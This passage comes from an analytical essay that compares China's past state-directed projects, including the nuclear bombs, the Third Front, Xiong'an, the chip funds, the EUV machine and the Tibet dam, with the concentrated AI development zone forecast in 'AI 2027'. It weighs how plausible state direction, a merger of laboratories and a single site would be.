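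DeepSeek, GDS, Alibaba and Huawei are all putting computers in or around Ulanqab without sharing them. The national computing network does the reverse, pooling computers that are in different places. If Beijing wanted a zone quickly, it could order the operators in Ulanqab to connect their campuses with a few kilometers of fiber and give one laboratory priority in using the combined computers. It would get several gigawatts in one place without moving any chips to the coast, though it would still have to make the owners cooperate.

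## What China's earlier state-directed projects show

China's government has made separate organizations work together before, most famously to build the atomic bomb. How relevant such projects are to AI 2027's zone depends on how similar their conditions were. A government can order engineers to copy a known machine more easily than it can order a discovery. It can reassign its own people and equipment, but has to buy or seize what belongs to others. Having a single customer also helps, because nobody else is waiting for the product. Secrecy and relocating people can each cause delays.

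### The bomb and the satellite

China's atomic bomb took almost ten years. *The short march to China's hydrogen bomb* (Zhang, 2024) dates the official start of the program to January 15, 1955, and the first explosion came on October 16, 1964. China first tested a hydrogen bomb just over two years later, in December 1966. The first satellite reached orbit in April 1970, 12 years after Mao Zedong called for one, because planners shelved the project for several years to concentrate on missiles.

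Chinese scientists had Soviet help in developing an atomic bomb. The Soviet Union promised in 1957 to supply a model bomb and technical data. It told Beijing in June 1959 that it would not, but by then it had helped a good deal. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Chinese Nuclear Program* (2018) adds that the project also benefited from Western sources. The uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou was nearly complete when Soviet support ended, according to the Foreign Broadcast Information Service's *Selections From 'China Today'* (1988), a US government translation of China's official nuclear history.

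The leadership treated the bomb as urgent. In September 1962, the ministry in charge proposed to test one in the winter of 1964. In November 1962, the leadership set up a commission of seven vice premiers and seven ministers under Premier Zhou Enlai. The ministry met its target slightly ahead of schedule.

The state got people and equipment for its nuclear program mostly by reassigning them. In July 1961, the Chinese Communist Party Central Committee's *Decision with respect to Several Issues Concerning Strengthening Atomic Energy Industrial Infrastructure* transferred 178 senior scientists, engineers and managers to the nuclear ministry and gave them less than three months to arrive. The ministry also received a mine-shaft crew, two technical schools, several instrument factories and a trade-union sanatorium. All of these came from other parts of the party-state, so the state did not have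 to compensate shareholders or compete with other employers.

The nuclear weapons program also had priority access to scarce computing power. In 1960 its theorists worked in shifts around the clock with desk calculators. The Chinese Academy of Sciences later gave their calculations priority on the 104, the fastest computer in China, which stayed at the academy's computing institute. In late 1965 the physicist Yu Min took a team to Shanghai to use a computer there, and in about 100 days they found a hydrogen bomb design that worked. So Beijing has directed computing power to one strategic project before, without moving the computers.

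The nuclear program also had a secret site, Base 221, on the high plateau of Qinghai province. In 1958 officials created an organization to build it, but most weapons research stayed in Beijing until around 1964. Builders slept in tents, and the base assigned 1,500 people to farming, herding and fishing because food was short. The weapons academy moved its headquarters there in March 1965, five months after the first test. A data center takes much less time to build than a town on a cold plateau, but even in this program, which had the full support of China's leadership, researchers did much of their best thinking before they moved.

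Base 221 was one of several sites in China's nuclear weapons program. The World of Chinese's *Factory 221* (2015) calls it the final stop on an assembly line, and counts more than 20 national departments and 900 factories that helped produce the enriched uranium. A plant at Lanzhou enriched the uranium, plants at Jiuquan and Baotou made components, and the nuclear tests took place at Lop Nur in Xinjiang.

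### The merger behind the hydrogen bomb

The hydrogen bomb is a better comparison for AGI than the atomic bomb, because Chinese scientists did not know how to build a hydrogen bomb. They searched American and Soviet newspapers and found only one sentence about the physicist Edward Teller's "brilliant idea", with no explanation of the idea.

China's nuclear weapons program is the best precedent for a merger of laboratories. In December 1960, officials set up a separate group at the Institute of Atomic Energy to study hydrogen bomb theory, so that the atomic bomb's designers could concentrate on their own work. The group grew to nearly 40 people, with Yu Min among its leading members. Another team at the weapons institute spent about a year on a Soviet design called the "layer cake" before concluding that it could not lead to a true hydrogen bomb. In January 1965 the ministry merged the two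 groups. Their ideas failed for months, but they found a workable design within about a year and tested it ahead of their 1968 target.

The merger probably helped, but the groups had already spent four years exploring different ideas that they could then combine. A merger in 1961 might have put everyone to work on the layer cake design. Merging Alibaba's researchers with ByteDance's would also be much harder, because the scientists in the earlier project worked for the same ministry by the end and had no products to sell.

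### Secrecy and its price

China kept the design of its first atomic bomb secret, but not the test site. The bomb makers used code words even among themselves. The China Project's *The story of China's first atomic bomb* describes leaders waiting for news of "Miss Qiu" at her "dressing table", which meant the bomb on its tower in the desert. American satellites still photographed Lop Nur, and the US secretary of state, Dean Rusk, publicly predicted a test about two weeks before it happened. But American analysts had expected a plutonium bomb and were surprised to find that it used uranium. Foreign governments might similarly be able to watch the buildings at a guarded AI site but not the research.

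This concentration of effort took resources the country badly needed elsewhere. *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* quotes guidelines from July 1958 under which all other reconstruction projects "will have to take second place." The program kept its priority even during the famine that began soon afterward and killed tens of millions of people. Other military projects suffered too. The ministry paused its plutonium production line to finish the uranium one, and the state left nuclear submarines out of its reactor construction plans until 1965. A Chinese leader who gave most new chips to one laboratory would likewise be putting one project ahead of others, though with far less at stake for ordinary people.

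### The Third Front

In 1964, Mao decided that Chinese industry was too exposed to attack, because much of it was on the coast and in the northeast, within reach of American or Soviet bombers. The government responded with the Third Front, a program to build factories, mines, railways and weapons plants in the mountains of the interior. Between 1964 and 1980, the program cost around 200 billion yuan, roughly 40% of the country's investment in construction and equipment, and about four million people worked on it.

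Planners wanted the plants near mountains, dispersed and hidden. Some factories had workshops spread along several kilometers of valley. The nuclear weapons academy joined the move in 1969, when it began relocating from Base 221 in Qinghai to Sichuan. Its headquarters had been at the base for only a few years.

The Third Front shows that a Chinese government can send capital and people where it wants on an enormous scale. This was much easier because the government owned the factories, assigned workers to their jobs and mostly built things that engineers already understood. But it used that power to spread out its most important industries, whereas AI 2027 has Beijing respond to a foreign threat by gathering its most important machines on the coast.

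Today's leaders might judge the danger of attack differently, because China now has nuclear weapons to deter one and modern missiles can hit Sichuan as easily as Jiangsu. These leaders also know that dispersal left many of the mountain plants far from their suppliers and customers, and that from the 1980s the government closed them, merged them or moved them to cities. That experience might lead them to prefer a few large sites to hundreds of small ones, but they would still have a reason to avoid having just one.

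### Xiong'an and how slowly people move

In April 2017, the Chinese government announced a new city called Xiong'an, about 100 km south of Beijing, and described it as a plan for the next thousand years. It intended to move state company headquarters, universities and hospitals there from the crowded capital. Xi personally backed the project, and the state controlled most of the organizations it wanted to move.

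By spring 2024, builders had put up more than 4,000 buildings in Xiong'an, and investment had passed 670 billion yuan. Organizations moved more slowly than construction. The first group of Beijing universities began building campuses there only around the end of 2023, and most of the staff whom planners hoped to attract were still working in Beijing in 2024. Managers had to consider schools, spouses' jobs and the loss of a Beijing address, and a government order to build a headquarters does not resolve those concerns for employees.

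Xiong'an is an imperfect comparison because China is not racing a rival to build it, it has no deadline in the next year or two, and it needs hundreds of thousands of people. The zone might need only a few thousand, and Beijing could pay them well. Still, if state employees take this long to move about an hour away by train, AI 2027 is right not to date the researchers' move to Tianwan. The chips would arrive first, and many researchers could use them from Beijing, Hangzhou or Shenzhen unless the site's security rules prohibited it.

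### How Beijing runs its chip race

China's effort to make its own advanced chips is a better guide to how Beijing now organizes a technology race. These chips matter to the leadership at least as much as AI does, and foreign restrictions have made making them domestically more urgent.

China's central government set up national semiconductor funds in 2014, 2019 and 2024, with 138.7 billion, 204 billion and 344 billion yuan respectively. The funds bought stakes in many companies, including competitors, instead of creating a single national chipmaker. The results are mixed. China aimed to meet 70% of its own semiconductor needs by 2025, but according to estimates Bartley cites, it met about 30% in 2024. In 2022, corruption investigators detained several people who had managed the funds' money.

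The secret part of the effort looks more like what AI 2027 predicts. Chipmakers use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to print the circuits of the most advanced chips. Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines, and it has never sold one to China. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that a team in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV machine in early 2025, after a six-year government effort.

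The working conditions are close to those of the zone. Former ASML engineers received identity cards with false names and had to use them at work. Huawei employees on semiconductor teams often sleep on site and cannot go home during the work week, and those with sensitive jobs have limited access to their phones. Teams do not know what other teams are doing. At least some skilled people have accepted these rules, although the AI Futures Project expected many researchers to quit under such conditions. Pay may be part of the reason, since China's recruitment drive offered signing bonuses starting at 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000). Many of the former ASML engineers had also recently retired, so they gave up less than a young AI researcher with several job offers would.

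The project's organization looks less like the single zone in AI 2027. The government runs it, and Huawei coordinates thousands of engineers at companies and state institutes around the country. An institute in Changchun, in the northeast, worked on the optics, and researchers in Shanghai have been patenting light sources. Only some of the work takes place in the Shenzhen laboratory. The participants keep their separate owners and locations.

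Huawei has a similar role with the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that Huawei invests in toolmakers and helps get their machines into factories, including SMIC's. Lin Qingyuan, an analyst at Bernstein, calls this "a project management role" and says the work needs a central power to coordinate thousands of vendors and customers. This coordination is difficult because a chipmaker loses money when an untested machine ruins its silicon. But these firms mostly sell to each other, so a toolmaker gains a customer by cooperating with Huawei, whereas Zhipu might lose one by cooperating with Alibaba, its competitor.

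Progress has been real but slow. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reports that China began producing its own advanced DUV machines in July 2026. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts output at five a year, against 130 for ASML, and reports that the EUV prototype had still made no chips by August. The government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, though people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic. Either date would be impressive, since ASML needed 18 years to get from its first prototype to commercial chips. But Chinese engineers are copying an existing machine with the help of former ASML staff and salvaged ASML parts, and the job will still have taken about a decade.

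China's EUV project stayed secret for several years, until at least two people who knew about it talked to Reuters. IT之家's *余承东：EUV光刻机是制造先进芯片的关键，国内目前正在研发* (2026) reported that by September 2026 Richard Yu, a Huawei executive, was telling foreign journalists that China was developing EUV machines. An AI project that began in mid-2026 could therefore stay hidden through 2027 if it were no bigger than a laboratory and its suppliers.

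Beijing already has people who could run a national AI project. State media have identified Ding Xuexiang, the vice premier who toured data centers in May 2026, as the leader of China's semiconductor strategy. He heads the Communist Party's Central Science and Technology Commission. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, briefs senior leaders on the chip work. Beijing could adapt this arrangement to AI without creating a new kind of institution.

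### One huge site in Tibet

China can build at the scale of the zone. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang launched a hydropower project on the Yarlung Tsangpo river in Tibet. Owen Au and Ryan Wu (China Brief, 2025) put its cost at 1.2 trillion yuan ($168 billion), five times that of the Three Gorges Dam. Its five linked power stations could generate 300 billion kilowatt-hours a year, more than eight times what a 4 GW zone would use.

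The government created a new state company, China Yajiang Group, to build and run the project. A deputy head of the National Energy Administration became its chairman, and more than 100 people came from the Three Gorges company and other big state firms to start planning. The company is also recruiting nationwide for people who can adapt to long-term work in Tibet. If Beijing wanted to build the zone, a natural model would be a new central company like this one, with one budget and experienced managers transferred from elsewhere.

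The zone's budget would be similar to the dam's. If it cost as much per gigawatt as OpenAI's site at Abilene, 4 GW would come to very roughly $100–160 billion. But the dam has no fixed deadline, while AI 2027 gives the zone little more than a year. Chinese firms can also supply the tunnels, concrete and turbines that will make up most of the dam's cost, but they can't yet make enough chips, which would make up most of the zone's.

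Geography also determined the dam's location, because the river drops steeply at one bend and the power stations have to be there. A data center has no similar need to be at Tianwan. Although the dam concentrates power production in one place, most of its electricity will go to users elsewhere, mainly in the eastern provinces.

### The projects side by side

| Project | Design known at the start? | State owned the inputs? | One customer? | People had to move? | Secrecy held? |
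|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, 1955–64 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | For the design, but not the test site |
| Hydrogen bomb, 1960–67 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | For the design |
| Third Front, 1964–80 | Mostly | Yes | Mostly the state | Yes, about 4 million | Partly |
| Xiong'an, from 2017 | Yes | Mostly | No | Yes, slowly | Public project |
| Chip funds, from 2014 | Mostly, but abroad | Partly | No | No | Public project |
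| EUV machine, from about 2019 | Yes, by copying ASML | Partly | A few chipmakers | Some did | Until December 2025 |
| Yarlung Tsangpo dam, from 2025 | Yes | Yes | State grid companies | Yes | Public project |
| The zone in AI 2027 | Partly | Mostly not | Yes, but many others want the chips | Yes | Probably not for the site |

Of the parts of AI 2027's prediction, state direction has the most support from these earlier projects. In the bomb, EUV machine and dam projects, leaders chose a technical goal, put a senior official or commission in charge and gave it priority for years. In AI 2027, the state does not take ownership of the companies, and the EUV project shows that it doesn't need to, since Huawei coordinates that project as a private company.

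There is much less precedent for the merger. The hydrogen bomb is the only good example in the table, and it involved small groups of state scientists. In recent projects, Beijing has usually named a coordinator and let the participants stay separate. For AI, this might mean that DeepSeek or Huawei assigns tasks to other companies, which would resemble AI 2027's collective in late 2026 more than the merged organization that follows.

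Earlier projects suggest that Beijing's ability to direct chips depends on who owns them. The nuclear ministry got factories and computer time because the state owned everything, and the Third Front worked the same way. Central direction has been weaker over private owners and ambitious local governments. Au and Wu report that in 2023 Beijing banned new large data centers outside the hubs of East Data West Computing, yet Jiujiang, which has no hub, was still offering subsidies for computing in 2026. The chip funds directed money well enough, but advanced chips are harder to obtain than money. Beijing would find it easier to direct chips that state carriers buy or SMIC produces than chips that Alibaba has already installed.

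The earlier projects give the least support to the idea of a single site. Only the dam was entirely a single-site project, for reasons that do not apply to computers. Base 221 and the Shenzhen laboratory were guarded sites within much larger networks, and the Third Front deliberately dispersed industry that had been concentrated. If Beijing started a secret AGI project, these cases suggest that it would have a lead company and a closed laboratory for perhaps a few hundred people, while most of the chips would be in data centers elsewhere. The researchers might still live much as AI 2027 describes.

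### The projects that people remember

Any list like this one favors successes. The Chinese government coined the phrase "Two Bombs, One Satellite" in 1999 to celebrate three achievements, and it has no equally famous phrase for failed projects. The official nuclear history has the same bias, describing scientists who "victoriously completed" their designs and tests but saying little about wasted effort. Zhang's account may share this bias because it depends heavily on Chinese memoirs and official publications.

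A fairer list would include the plutonium plant that soldiers dug into a mountain at Fuling, near Chongqing. Work began in 1967 as part of the Third Front and involved tens of thousands of people. The government stopped it in 1984, when the plant was about 85% complete and had never produced any plutonium. The state owned everything, the plant had one customer and the project stayed secret, so it passed most of the tests in the table. It failed because the government's priorities changed before it was finished. The zone would face less of that risk if it filled up in a year than if chips arrived slowly.

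The list should also include Wuhan Hongxin, a chipmaker founded in 2017 that planned to invest 128 billion yuan. It ran out of money, and the local government took it over in 2020 before it had made any chips. Lithography may have its own examples. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) quotes Ahn Jin-ho, a materials scientist in Seoul, who remembers the excitement over an earlier Chinese lithography machine but has yet to hear of anyone using it in mass production. Another Korean scientist, Kim Hyung-joon, says state-backed projects publicize prototypes partly because they have to show results. One recent prototype, a start-up's EUV light source, produces 15 watts, while commercial machines use around 250 watts or more. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) reports that it is three to five years from mass production.

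The bias is probably worst for secret projects, which are most like the zone. A successful bomb test is hard to hide, but a government can keep a failed plant secret for as long as it wants. China did not declassify the site at Fuling until 2002, 18 years after work there stopped.
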